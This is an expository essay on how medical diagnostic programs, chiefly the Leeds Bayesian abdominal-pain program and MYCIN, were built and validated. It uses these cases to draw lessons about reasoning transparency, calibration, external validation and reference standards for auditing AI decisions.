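# What validating medical belief-network systems teaches about auditing AI decisions

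## Belief networks, rules and the ways to check a diagnostic program

A medical diagnostic program takes a doctor's observations of a patient and returns the diseases that could explain them, usually with a measure of how likely each one is. In 1959, Ledley and Lusted proposed using probabilities to do this. Working programs followed in the 1960s and early 1970s, and several of them outperformed experienced physicians, as Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani recount in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992). Critics then argued that the method's assumptions were too crude for realistic medicine, and many researchers switched to if-then rules and scoring schemes. Researchers returned to probability in the 1980s with the belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with a table of probabilities for each. More recent systems increasingly use machine learning to get their knowledge from data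 instead of having a person write it out.

The older programs matter to anyone auditing an AI system, that is, judging whether people can rely on its decisions and the reasons behind them. Their builders wrote the medical knowledge in a form that a doctor could read line by line, and researchers also compared the programs' answers with surgeons' findings and specialists' judgments. We can therefore ask which faults people found by reading the programs and which they found only by testing them.

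### The parts of a program

Every diagnostic program works with findings and diseases. A finding is anything the doctor can enter, such as a symptom, a physical sign, a test result or the patient's age. The diseases are the diagnoses the program can give, so it can never diagnose an illness that isn't among them. The knowledge base stores the rules, scores or probabilities that link findings to diseases. An inference method combines the knowledge base with one patient's findings to produce a differential diagnosis, a list, usually ranked, of the diseases that could explain those findings.

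The numbers in a program's knowledge base can be wrong, or its inference method can combine them incorrectly, and either fault can occur without the other. The arithmetic of probability shows how the second fault occurs.

### Bayes' theorem and evidence counted twice

Doctors find it easier to say how often appendicitis causes tenderness than how often tenderness means appendicitis. The figure for how often tenderness means appendicitis also shifts from clinic to clinic, because it depends on how common appendicitis and its rivals are among the patients who come in. Heckerman and colleagues give both reasons for storing the probability of a finding given a disease, and leaving it to Bayes' theorem to turn the relation round. For two competing diseases the theorem has a short form:

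posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how probable the two diseases are before the doctor notes the finding. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding in patients with one disease divided by its probability in patients with the other.

In the 1972 Leeds series of 304 emergency patients with abdominal pain, 28 per cent had appendicitis and 49 per cent had non-specific pain, for which the surgeons found no apparent cause. If we consider only these two diagnoses, the prior odds of appendicitis are 0.28 to 0.49, or 4 to 7, a probability of 4/11, or 0.36. Two findings with invented frequencies illustrate how the odds change. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen occurs in 70 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 30 per cent of those with non-specific pain, so its likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds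 of 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57. Flinching when the doctor presses there occurs in 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, a ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 8 to 3 and the probability to 0.73.

Suppose, though, that flinching depends only on tenderness. Whichever disease they have, 82.5 per cent of tender patients flinch and 7.5 per cent of other patients do. These figures give the same 60 and 30 per cent as above. But once the doctor has found tenderness, flinching is equally common under both diagnoses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the probability.

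| Findings noted | Multiplying both ratios | Correct, if flinching depends only on tenderness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Tenderness | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tenderness and flinching | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The multiplication has counted one piece of evidence twice. People make the same mistake. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado describe how people who overlook the dependence between items of evidence count it twice and arrive at too high a probability.

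Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent given the disease, meaning that once the doctor knows the disease, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of another. Simple Bayes applies Bayes' theorem as if this were true of all findings. The early programs also assumed that each patient had exactly one of the listed diseases.

Builders accepted these assumptions because the alternative was impractical. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) shows that with n diseases and m findings, each present or absent, the unrestricted calculation needs 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) probabilities for the findings alone. Ten diseases and twenty findings would take about a billion. Simple Bayes needs 209, including the disease frequencies.

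The evidence on how much harm the shortcut does is mixed. Real findings do depend on one another. Heckerman and colleagues note that in certain diseases of the lymph node, an abundance of follicles (round clusters of cells) greatly raises the chance that the nearby channels, the sinuses, are partly or wholly destroyed. They also cite work in which a simple Bayes program became significantly less accurate as its builders added findings, which the investigators attributed to the findings not being independent. Yet *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, a comparison on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, found no significant gain in accuracy from accounting for interactions between findings.

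The worked example suggests how such results can be consistent. Appendicitis is the more probable diagnosis at both 0.57 and 0.73, so a test that counts only correct first choices would score the double-counting program as right, even though its probability is quite inaccurate. More repeated evidence, or a rival disease with a closer score, could still change the ranking.

### What a belief network adds

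*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1986), describes a way to represent the necessary dependences and leave out the others. A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a graph whose nodes are uncertain variables and whose arrows, or arcs, mark direct dependence. No path along the arrows may lead back to its start. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it.

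The network for the flinching patient has three nodes in a row, disease → tenderness → flinching. The table for disease holds the prior probabilities, the table for tenderness holds 0.7 and 0.3, and the table for flinching holds 0.825 and 0.075. The program finds the probability of any complete combination of disease and findings by multiplying one entry from each table. The probability of appendicitis with both findings is 4/11 × 0.7 × 0.825 = 0.21, and that of non-specific pain with both findings is 7/11 × 0.3 × 0.825 = 0.1575. The ratio is 4 to 3, so the probability of appendicitis given both findings is 0.57, which is correct.

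The network has no arrow from disease to flinching, so its builder is asserting that disease affects flinching only through tenderness. Simple Bayes is also a network, with an arrow from the disease to each finding and none between the findings. Anyone who uses it assumes that the findings are independent given the disease. Each missing arrow is therefore a medical claim that others can dispute. Pearl points out that these claims stay in the model however carelessly the builder fills in the numbers, so an examiner can question the network's structure before looking at the probabilities.

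Needing fewer probabilities made large probabilistic programs feasible. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) link the return of probability in expert systems to researchers' realisation that they could use the independence assumptions already implicit in experts' knowledge. The tables can still grow large, since a finding with k possible causes needs 2ᵏ rows unless the builder uses a standard shortcut such as the noisy-OR, which needs roughly one number per cause.

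An if-then rule looks just as readable. It links a piece of evidence to a conclusion, with a number for the strength of the link (called a certainty factor in the infection program MYCIN), and the program applies it regardless of what else is on record. This is harmless when a rule holds without exception, but an uncertain rule can give a wrong result. Heckerman and colleagues show this with the rule "if peritonitis, then appendicitis" (peritonitis is inflammation of the lining of the abdomen). Suppose the patient has vaginal bleeding. That makes a ruptured ectopic pregnancy more likely, and with it peritonitis, so the rule raises the likelihood of appendicitis. In fact appendicitis has become less likely, because the ruptured pregnancy would account for the peritonitis by itself, an effect called explaining away. A belief network handles this by giving peritonitis an arrow from each cause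 and a table of its probability under each combination of causes.

Rules can imitate the effect, but many are needed. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), did it by writing a rule for almost every combination of observations. In their example, adding one consideration doubled the number of rules, while the belief network needed a new node and one revised table. A more serious problem for an auditor is that the assumptions behind rules are hidden. Heckerman and colleagues found that the common rule and scoring schemes still assumed conditional independence. With more than two competing diseases, those schemes assumed even more of it than simple Bayes, without stating it.

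A learned system gives the reader even less to inspect. Schwartz, Wiles and colleagues (1993), in *Connectionist rule based and Bayesian decision aids*, a study from the abdominal pain field, observed that neural networks store knowledge mathematically, in a form that is difficult to interpret in the terms of the problem. No weight in such a network represents tenderness or the claim that tenderness causes flinching. Some examiners cannot see even the weights. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that developers can make certain black-box models available only as a software object or through a particular server. An outsider can then only submit cases and collect answers.

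### Four things an examiner can check

An examiner can check a diagnostic program's answers to submitted cases, its reasoning in a single case, its stored knowledge, and what happens to patients when doctors use it. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that the program would pass the others.

Checking a diagnostic program's answers requires a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the testing of MYCIN, distinguishes what eventually turns out to be true from what a human expert concludes given the same information as the program. The two can differ, for example when a rare bacterium that no specialist expected grows in the laboratory. A program that agreed with the specialists would then be wrong when judged by the outcome but right when judged by expert opinion.

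The choice of reference standard can also make a program look more accurate than it is, even when researchers disclose that standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, found that under the main reporting guidelines, researchers should describe their reference standard but need not say whether they established it independently of the test. A study can therefore comply fully while scoring the program against other people's readings of the same image. The review mentions one such label that detected only 27 per cent of the disease visible in tissue under the microscope.

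If a program gives probabilities, the examiner should check that they are calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the cases given a probability of 70 per cent turn out true. This takes many cases, because nobody can observe a single patient's probability. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others from the same dataset. The model was fairly good at separating patients who died from those who survived, and its probabilities were well calibrated up to about 15 per cent, but above 20 per cent it overstated the risk. Counting the same evidence twice can likewise make the probabilities too extreme without changing the order of the diagnoses.

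External validation means testing the finished program on patients from places or times other than those it was built on. Randomly splitting one hospital's records into a building half and a testing half does not qualify, as *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, points out. Internal and external tests can give very different results. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after abdominal surgery, includes a model whose score for distinguishing patients with the outcome from those without it fell from 0.78 on internal data to 0.60 on external data, where 0.5 is chance. Only 15 of the 45 studies in that review made a strict test on later patients, at other centres or by independent investigators, and 9 reported an explicit calibration analysis.

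For this reason Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling a model "validated" merely because somebody has run a validation study. Performance varies with population, place and period, so a model has to be validated for a stated use. A model may also perform poorly in a validation study and still be called validated.

**The reasoning in one case.** A program can reach the right diagnosis through bad reasoning, as in the flinching example if the patient really has appendicitis. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, argued that evaluators should check a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final one, partly because the structure of the reasoning indicates how well the approach will scale up to larger fields of medicine. In a simple Bayes program, the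 reasoning is a short list of likelihood ratios that anyone can recheck with a calculator. Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, recommended the theorem to doctors for this reason, as an open system that makes its assumptions explicit.

An examiner can check the knowledge stored in a belief network without a patient. A specialist can review each arc and table for accuracy and judge whether any missing arcs should be there. The examiner can also use sensitivity analysis, changing a number or a link and measuring how much the conclusions change, to find where an error would matter. Corrections need checking too, because new knowledge can interact with old and spoil cases the program used to get right. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of past cases and rerunning all of them after every change.

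**The effect on patients.** Doctors may ignore a good program or make mistakes by following a poor one, and tests on stored records can't show whether they do. To find out, researchers have to compare treatment and outcomes with and without the program. Few models are tested this way. Collins and colleagues count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, over 300 for predicting cardiovascular disease and over 600 for the course of covid-19, and report that very few prediction models are in routine clinical use.

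## The Leeds abdominal pain program: high accuracy at home, lower accuracy elsewhere

Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his group at the University of Leeds built a simple Bayes program to diagnose acute abdominal pain, and over the next twenty years they tested it on many thousands of patients. They chose this problem because hospitals see it often, a few diseases account for nearly all cases, doctors diagnose it mainly from symptoms and physical signs, and an operation usually reveals the answer. Mistakes in either direction can also harm patients. A surgeon who operates too readily opens a healthy abdomen (a negative laparotomy), and one who waits too long may let the appendix burst (perforate).

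### Counting the probabilities

The program chose among seven categories: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), small-bowel obstruction, pancreatitis, perforated peptic ulcer, diverticular disease and non-specific pain. A doctor filled in a form with the patient's history and the results of the examination, and a research assistant typed it in. For each disease D, the program multiplied the frequency of the disease by the frequency of each recorded finding, f₁ to fₘ, among past patients with that disease. It then divided each product by the sum of all seven:

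P(D | f₁, …, fₘ) = P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × … × P(fₘ | D) ÷ (sum of the same product over the seven diseases)

The division makes the seven probabilities add up to 100 per cent for every patient, so the formula cannot show that a patient has none of the seven diseases. A woman with a bleeding ovarian cyst, which was not on the list, would still get seven probabilities, and one of them might be high.

The group counted the frequencies in the records of earlier patients, initially about 600. They also checked whether different doctors meant the same thing by the same entry on the form. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary by Hasman, describes how the group dropped the items that doctors interpreted too differently and wrote exact definitions for the rest.

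Counting frequencies takes a long time, and several researchers of the period proposed asking experienced doctors to estimate them instead. In 1972, Leaper and other members of the Leeds group tested that idea by comparing the program's performance with clinicians' estimates and with counted frequencies. According to Hasman, the estimates made the program significantly less accurate, and the group concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary. The program used Bayes' rule both times, so the loss of accuracy came from the estimates. An examiner could have compared the two sets of numbers and seen that they differed, but would have needed patient cases to find out which set was better.

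Counted frequencies have their own weakness: they describe the patients of the hospital where they were counted, and patients elsewhere may differ. The group's first trial could not reveal this because it took place in Leeds, where the frequencies came from.

### The 1972 trial

From January to the start of December 1971, the group followed every eligible emergency patient with abdominal pain on one surgical unit at the General Infirmary at Leeds, 304 in all. They excluded patients who could not give a history and one whose diagnosis remained in doubt even after an operation. For each patient, they entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had obtained on first seeing the patient. They withheld the program's answer from the clinical team so that it could not influence treatment. The reference standard was the final diagnosis, which the surgeons made at operation in most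 cases.

The program gave the highest probability to the correct disease in 279 patients, or 91.8 per cent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6 per cent. Registrars were right 77.0 per cent of the time and house surgeons, the most junior doctors on the team, 72.2 per cent.

The comparison with the registrars is the fairest, because they and the program worked from the same findings. Senior doctors often arrived some hours later, when the signs were clearer, an advantage the researchers knowingly accepted.

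The group also counted as failures ten cases the program could not handle. Eight patients had conditions outside its list, such as a perforated cancer of the bowel, and for the other two the doctors could not agree on what findings to enter. Without these ten, the program was right in 279 of 294 cases, or 94.9 per cent, but the group called that figure unrealistic because a hospital cannot know in advance that a patient has one of the listed diseases.

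The program and the doctors differed mostly in how well they told appendicitis from non-specific pain. The program recognised 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior doctors recognised 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27. The surgeons performed more than twenty negative laparotomies, and they watched six patients with appendicitis for over eight hours before deciding to operate.

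These are strong results for one unit, but the reference standard is weaker than it looks for the largest category, non-specific pain, which made up about half the series. That diagnosis meant only that nobody had found a cause. The researchers also used the category for a few patients with identifiable conditions that needed no surgery, such as urinary infections, so "non-specific pain" counted as a correct answer for them.

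The group reported that the program gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7 per cent, but did not check whether the program's probabilities were calibrated.

The trial also did not test the program in the way the group meant it to be used. They compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor can accept or disregard, and denied having created "computer diagnosis". But they had measured the program alone against doctors alone, so it was still unknown whether a doctor would do better with the program than without it.

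In a 1974 follow-up, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the doctors themselves had improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and the rate of negative laparotomies dropped sharply. After the trial ended in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels.

The researchers suggested that doctors had benefited in the short term from constant feedback and from the discipline of having to collect complete findings, in defined terms, for the computer. If so, part of the benefit did not come from Bayes' theorem. The relapse suggests that the doctors had not learned a lasting skill, or that they had worked more carefully while researchers were watching.

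### Eight hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, reported a much larger trial in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986). They installed the program on small desktop computers in eight English hospitals, where over 250 doctors took part. The stored frequencies now came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. They studied 16,737 patients, 4,075 in a baseline period before installation and 12,662 in a test period afterwards.

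Their main measure was the diagnostic accuracy of the junior doctor who first saw each patient. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the discharge diagnosis, under criteria that the project leaders had agreed in advance.

| Measure | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
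| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Management errors that delayed surgery by 24 hours or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in deaths. Adams and colleagues wrote in the abstract that observed mortality fell by 22.0 per cent, but in the body of the paper they gave a p-value of 0.34. If nothing had changed the risk of death, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. The percentages correspond to roughly 49 deaths in the baseline period and 116 in the test period.

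The paper acknowledged that there were few deaths and that the fall in deaths was not statistically significant, but argued that the drop in serious management errors still suggested a lower risk for patients. Deaths associated with such errors did fall significantly, from 0.17 to 0.04 per cent, but these rates represent only about seven deaths in the first group and about five in a second group three times as large. Anyone who read only the abstract would have been more confident that the program saved lives than these data justify.

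The gain in diagnostic accuracy is far too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. The hospitals changed more than one thing at once, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Adams and colleagues confirmed that the patient mix and arrival rate were similar in both periods. They also recognised that people may work better when they know they are being studied, the Hawthorne effect, and said that a staggered design in four of the hospitals corrected for it.

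Part of the reported improvement also came from the scoring. The researchers counted it as an error when the first doctor recorded no diagnosis, and such cases fell from 14 per cent to 2 per cent. When the doctor did record a diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53 to about 67 per cent, a gain of about 14 percentage points, compared with 20 in the headline figures.

The discharge diagnosis is also a less independent reference standard than a finding at operation, because in the test period the team that wrote it could have seen the program's suggestion earlier in the patient's stay. An operation would expose a mistaken suggestion, but there is no such check when a patient recovers without surgery. At the three hospitals where patients came in through an emergency department with a computer, about 63 per cent had a final diagnosis of non-specific pain.

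In four of the trial's hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the structured form, the second used the form and the computer, the third used the form and received feedback on its own performance, and the fourth had all three. With forms alone, the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. With forms and computers it reached 64.8 per cent, and with feedback added every hospital averaged at least 68 per cent.

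All these doctors were filling in forms and knew about the study, so the Hawthorne effect matters less when comparing the groups with each other than when comparing them with the baseline. Doctors using paper forms alone achieved more than half of the improvement seen with forms and computers together. In the study's statistical analysis, forms and computers contributed about equally.

### Why the program's own accuracy fell

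The doctors' improvement drew attention away from the program's drop in accuracy. In the 5,739 cases where somebody had used the computer and the final diagnosis was known, the disease it ranked most probable was correct in 3,911, or 68.2 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent in Leeds.

An independent test in Scotland produced lower figures still. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Graham Sutton compared an abdominal pain program called CAD-A, and an amended version called DIAG, with clinicians on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. CAD-A was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the hospital, and DIAG in 56 to 62 per cent. The clinicians were right in 65 per cent at all three. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. But CAD-A did not recognise gynaecological and urological causes of pain, so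 part of its poor performance was due to its short list of diseases rather than Bayes' formula.

The drop has several plausible explanations, but only one can be measured from the trials. In the 1986 trial, doctors did not use the computer for cases they thought obvious, so the program was tested on a harder set of patients than in Leeds. When Adams and colleagues added these cases back, the program's accuracy rose to just over 70 per cent. Leaving out the easy cases therefore explains only a few points of the 24-point drop.

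Adams and colleagues pointed to the doctors' experience, since the original study had dealt with registrars and theirs with juniors. Inexperience would affect the program too, because it works only from the findings it is given. If an inexperienced doctor misses tenderness, the program multiplies in the wrong frequency, even if its arithmetic is correct. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to enter a junior's and a registrar's findings for the same patients and compare the program's answers, which they did not do.

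Doctors in different places also interpreted the terms on the form differently, according to Hasman. Suppose that doctors in one hospital record "guarding", a tensing of the muscles under the examining hand, only when it is strong, while those in another record it at the slightest resistance. The two hospitals will then record guarding at different rates for the same disease, so a stored frequency that is right for one will be wrong for the other. Hasman warned that using the system under these conditions could become dangerous, and noted that doctors needed training before it worked well in a new place.

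The mix of diseases also varies with who refers patients and where they arrive. In the 1972 trial, the prior odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain were 4 to 7. In the baseline period of the 1986 trial, surgeons found 479 inflamed appendices among 4,075 patients, about 12 per cent. Setting that against the 63 per cent with non-specific pain in the emergency departments gives odds of roughly 4 to 21.

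For the tender patient in the earlier worked example, the Leeds odds gave a 57 per cent probability of appendicitis. The second setting's odds give 31 per cent. A program that used the Leeds frequencies in the second setting would rank appendicitis first for every such patient and be wrong for more than two thirds of them, even though its likelihood ratio was correct. The 1986 version had replaced the Leeds frequencies with those of the international series, but the combined frequencies of 13 countries may not match those of any single English hospital either.

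Finally, the later program covered more conditions, including gynaecological and urological ones. This leaves fewer patients outside the program's scope, but it also means more diseases that the program has to distinguish. Hasman records that attempts to broaden the system beyond its original field made it less accurate. De Dombal came to believe that such a program should cover one area of medicine and, where possible, one clinical problem.

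The pattern extends beyond Leeds. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) pooled 32 studies of the accuracy of such tools and compared the results by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a patient with the disease divided by the odds in a patient without it. This ratio was 8.2 times as high in tests on new patients at the site where a tool was developed as in tests at an independent centre. It was 3.0 times as high when the developers ran the test as when outsiders did.

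For example, a tool that correctly classifies 90 per cent of patients with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9, or 81. Dividing that by 8.2 leaves about 10, the ratio for a tool that classifies roughly 76 per cent of each group correctly. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may contribute. It still suggests that an examiner should expect an accuracy figure like 91.8 per cent to fall when the tool is used elsewhere, even if everyone involved has been scrupulous.

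An examiner could have checked every frequency in the knowledge base against the Leeds records, found each one correct, and still not known that the same numbers were wrong for another hospital. Finding that out would have required the other hospital's own counts. The program's explicit structure makes the repair easier, because it stores the frequency of each disease separately from the frequencies of the findings. A hospital with a different mix of patients can count its diagnoses and replace the seven disease frequencies. If its doctors mean something different by "guarding", the repair takes a new survey or retraining.

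### The computer, the form and the feedback

Few hospitals used the program by the end of the 1980s. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) found that only two of seven health districts in north-west England kept it in routine use after a year's trial. Sutton (1989) reviewed the field in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* and wrote that studies of the program suffered from poor design, bias, selective reporting and statistical naivety. He also wrote that the program lacked "common sense" and was less accurate than clinicians.

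Sutton nevertheless accepted that patients had fared better in hospitals that introduced the system. He attributed much of this to the structured forms and some of it to telling doctors how well they had done, and he urged researchers to work on the forms and feedback instead of the computer.

The Leeds group had already conceded part of this. In 1986 Adams and colleagues described the computer as "merely a part" of a package that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work correctly, and they thought it facile to credit the computer with the whole improvement. Whether the computer added any benefit beyond that of the form remained in dispute.

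A program that is right less often than a doctor can still help if it is right in some cases the doctor gets wrong and the doctor can tell when to trust it. Sutton's accuracy figures therefore do not settle whether the program helps. The relevant test compares doctors who have only the form with doctors who have both the form and the program, and in 1986 the second group did better by eight points. There is similar evidence from some other hospitals, where the rates of perforated appendix and negative laparotomy drifted back towards their old levels when the computer was unavailable, even though the doctors still filled in the forms.

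De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam returned to the question in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (1991), which covered 12,506 patients over several periods. They compared three kinds of support for inexperienced doctors at a London emergency department and on the surgical wards of a Yorkshire hospital. The doctors used structured forms alone, forms with the program's advice on the current patient, or forms with a computer-based teaching package. Each kind of support improved diagnosis and decisions. Forms with the program's advice gave better results than forms alone, which answers Sutton's objection.

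But doctors who used the forms with the teaching package did at least as well as those who used the forms with the program's advice, even though the teaching package calculates nothing about the individual patient. De Dombal and colleagues welcomed this because hospitals that were nervous about a computer at the bedside could use it for teaching instead. The result also weakens the case that the diagnostic calculation produced the benefit. If doctors gain as much from studying with a computer as from consulting one, the program may have helped largely by reminding them what to look for and how much weight to give it.

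None of these comparisons is as reliable as a randomised trial. Adams and colleagues had argued that randomising individual patients would be difficult and would make doctors use the system unnaturally. But a trial can randomise groups instead. Liu and colleagues found one such study that met their standards, with four arms and 5,193 patients. Doctors without a decision tool admitted 42.8 per cent of their patients to hospital, while those with one of three combinations of support admitted 34.2 to 38.5 per cent.

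That agrees with the 1986 trial, where the admission rate at the three emergency-department hospitals fell from 55.8 to 47.4 per cent. But the randomised study gave no clear evidence of the other benefits reported in 1986. Rates of perforated appendix (p = 0.19) and negative laparotomy (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly between the arms. If about 12 per cent of the patients had appendicitis, each arm contained only about 150 cases, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, though it was less likely to miss a halving of the perforation rate like the one reported in 1986.

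Liu and colleagues also cast doubt on the safety suggested by the 1972 trial, in which the program missed almost no appendicitis. In 13 studies that compared the tools directly with unaided doctors, the tools raised about 38 per cent fewer false alarms. They may also have missed disease more often, at 1.34 times the doctors' rate, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. The reviewers judged the tools potentially useful for confirming appendicitis but unsuitable for ruling it out. They estimated, under stated assumptions, that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer-based tool.

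### Better formulas and better accountability

Simple Bayes ignores the way findings depend on one another, but in this field, formulas that account for this dependence mostly did not recover any of the lost accuracy.

CLRC, a machine-learning centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, worked with the Western General Hospital in Edinburgh on records of 6,387 patients, covering 33 symptoms and nine diseases. Simple Bayes was right in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for the consultants and 61 per cent for the junior doctors. A version that allowed for dependence between symptoms was right in 65 per cent.

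The likely reason is a shortage of data. If each symptom is simply present or absent, simple Bayes needs 305 numbers for this problem. The 33 symptoms form 528 pairs, and a program that accounts for how each pair occurs together in each of the nine diseases must estimate thousands more numbers from the same records, many of them from a handful of patients. Errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the false assumption of independence did.

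*The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* compared programs on cases of suspected gynaecological pain and also found no significant gain from allowing for interactions. It concluded that simple Bayes was near-optimal for the task and that, as far as accuracy was concerned, there was little point in pursuing programs built on hand-written medical knowledge.

The investigators still preferred the "nearest neighbours" method to simple Bayes for use in the clinic. This method finds the past patients most similar to the new one and bases its answer on their final diagnoses. With a new measure of similarity, it was at least as accurate as simple Bayes, and the investigators considered it more accountable.

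A simple Bayes program can show a doctor that tenderness multiplied the odds of appendicitis by 7/3, but the doctor must then decide whether to believe the number. A nearest-neighbours program is open in a different way, because it can show the records of a dozen earlier patients. A surgeon can judge from experience whether they resemble the current patient, but would still need to know how the program measures similarity, because that formula determines which records appear.

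## MYCIN and the blinded panel of specialists

The Leeds group could count how often each finding occurred in each disease, and an operation usually showed whether the program's diagnosis was right. The builders of MYCIN had less to go on. They began the program at Stanford University in the early 1970s to choose antibiotics for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), and later extended it to infectious meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Doctors often have to start treating these illnesses before they know the cause, because a laboratory usually takes 24 to 48 hours or longer to identify the organism. The team turned the knowledge of infectious-disease specialists into several hundred if-then rules and asked other specialists to judge the resulting advice.

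### How MYCIN reached its advice

Cohen's *Biomedical Knowledge Engineering and Infectious Diseases*, the project's funding application, gives a typical rule. If an organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from the conclusion it was trying to reach. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that concluded something about identity and checked their premises one at a time. If the staining result was missing, finding it became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules that could supply it. When the rules could not, it prompted the doctor, so nearly every question appeared because some rule required the answer.

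A rule's strength is its certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. A factor of 1 means the evidence proves the conclusion, −1 means it disproves it, and 0 means it makes no difference. A certainty factor is not a probability. For example, one rule for patients with very few white blood cells gives 0.75 to *E. coli* and 0.5 to each of two other bacteria. If these were probabilities of competing causes, they would add up to 175 per cent, which is impossible.

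When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them like this:

combined factor = x + y × (1 − x)

When two MYCIN rules support the same conclusion, the second removes a fraction of the remaining doubt equal to its own certainty factor. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* contains a real case, a 34-year-old man with meningitis. MYCIN had concluded with a certainty of 0.98 that his infection was bacterial. A rule about infections caught in hospital gives 0.75 to *E. coli*, and MYCIN multiplied this by 0.98, the certainty of the rule's weakest premise, to get 0.735. A rule about white blood cells also gave 0.735. The first rule left a doubt of 0.265, so the combined factor was 0.735 + 0.735 × 0.265, or 0.93.

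During this consultation MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. The printout listed the five premises MYCIN had already established, including that the infection was bacterial, and showed what it would conclude if the sixth, that the patient caught the infection in hospital, was also true. The doctor could type WHY again to see which larger goal the rule served.

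To check a premise, the doctor typed HOW and the premise's number. When asked why it had concluded that the infection was bacterial, MYCIN listed seven rules with a figure beside each. The annotation describes these figures as the strength of the evidence from each rule, but they appear to be running totals. The second rule, about protein in the spinal fluid, was worth 0.4 for this patient. The figure beside it is 0.51, which is the result of combining 0.4 with the 0.19 from the first rule. A doctor who read each figure as the strength of a single rule would have overestimated several of the rules.

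Apart from that ambiguity, these were faithful explanations, because MYCIN displayed the same rules that it had used to reach its conclusions.

### Judging advice that has no single right answer

The team could not judge MYCIN by patient outcomes alone, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. The researchers therefore used specialists' approval as their reference standard.

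*The Problem of Evaluation* describes three studies. In the first, five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases of bacteraemia. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, did the same for another 15 patients. The evaluators approved about 75 per cent of the advice in each study. This disappointed the team, which had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before anyone used the program on patients.

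The evaluators in these two studies knew they were judging a computer. One objected that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The team suspected the evaluators were holding the program to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant, and did not know what score a human consultant would get.

The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules for meningitis chose ten difficult cases of the disease, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

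Eight specialists from outside Stanford then received the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one came from a computer. For each case, they wrote down their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

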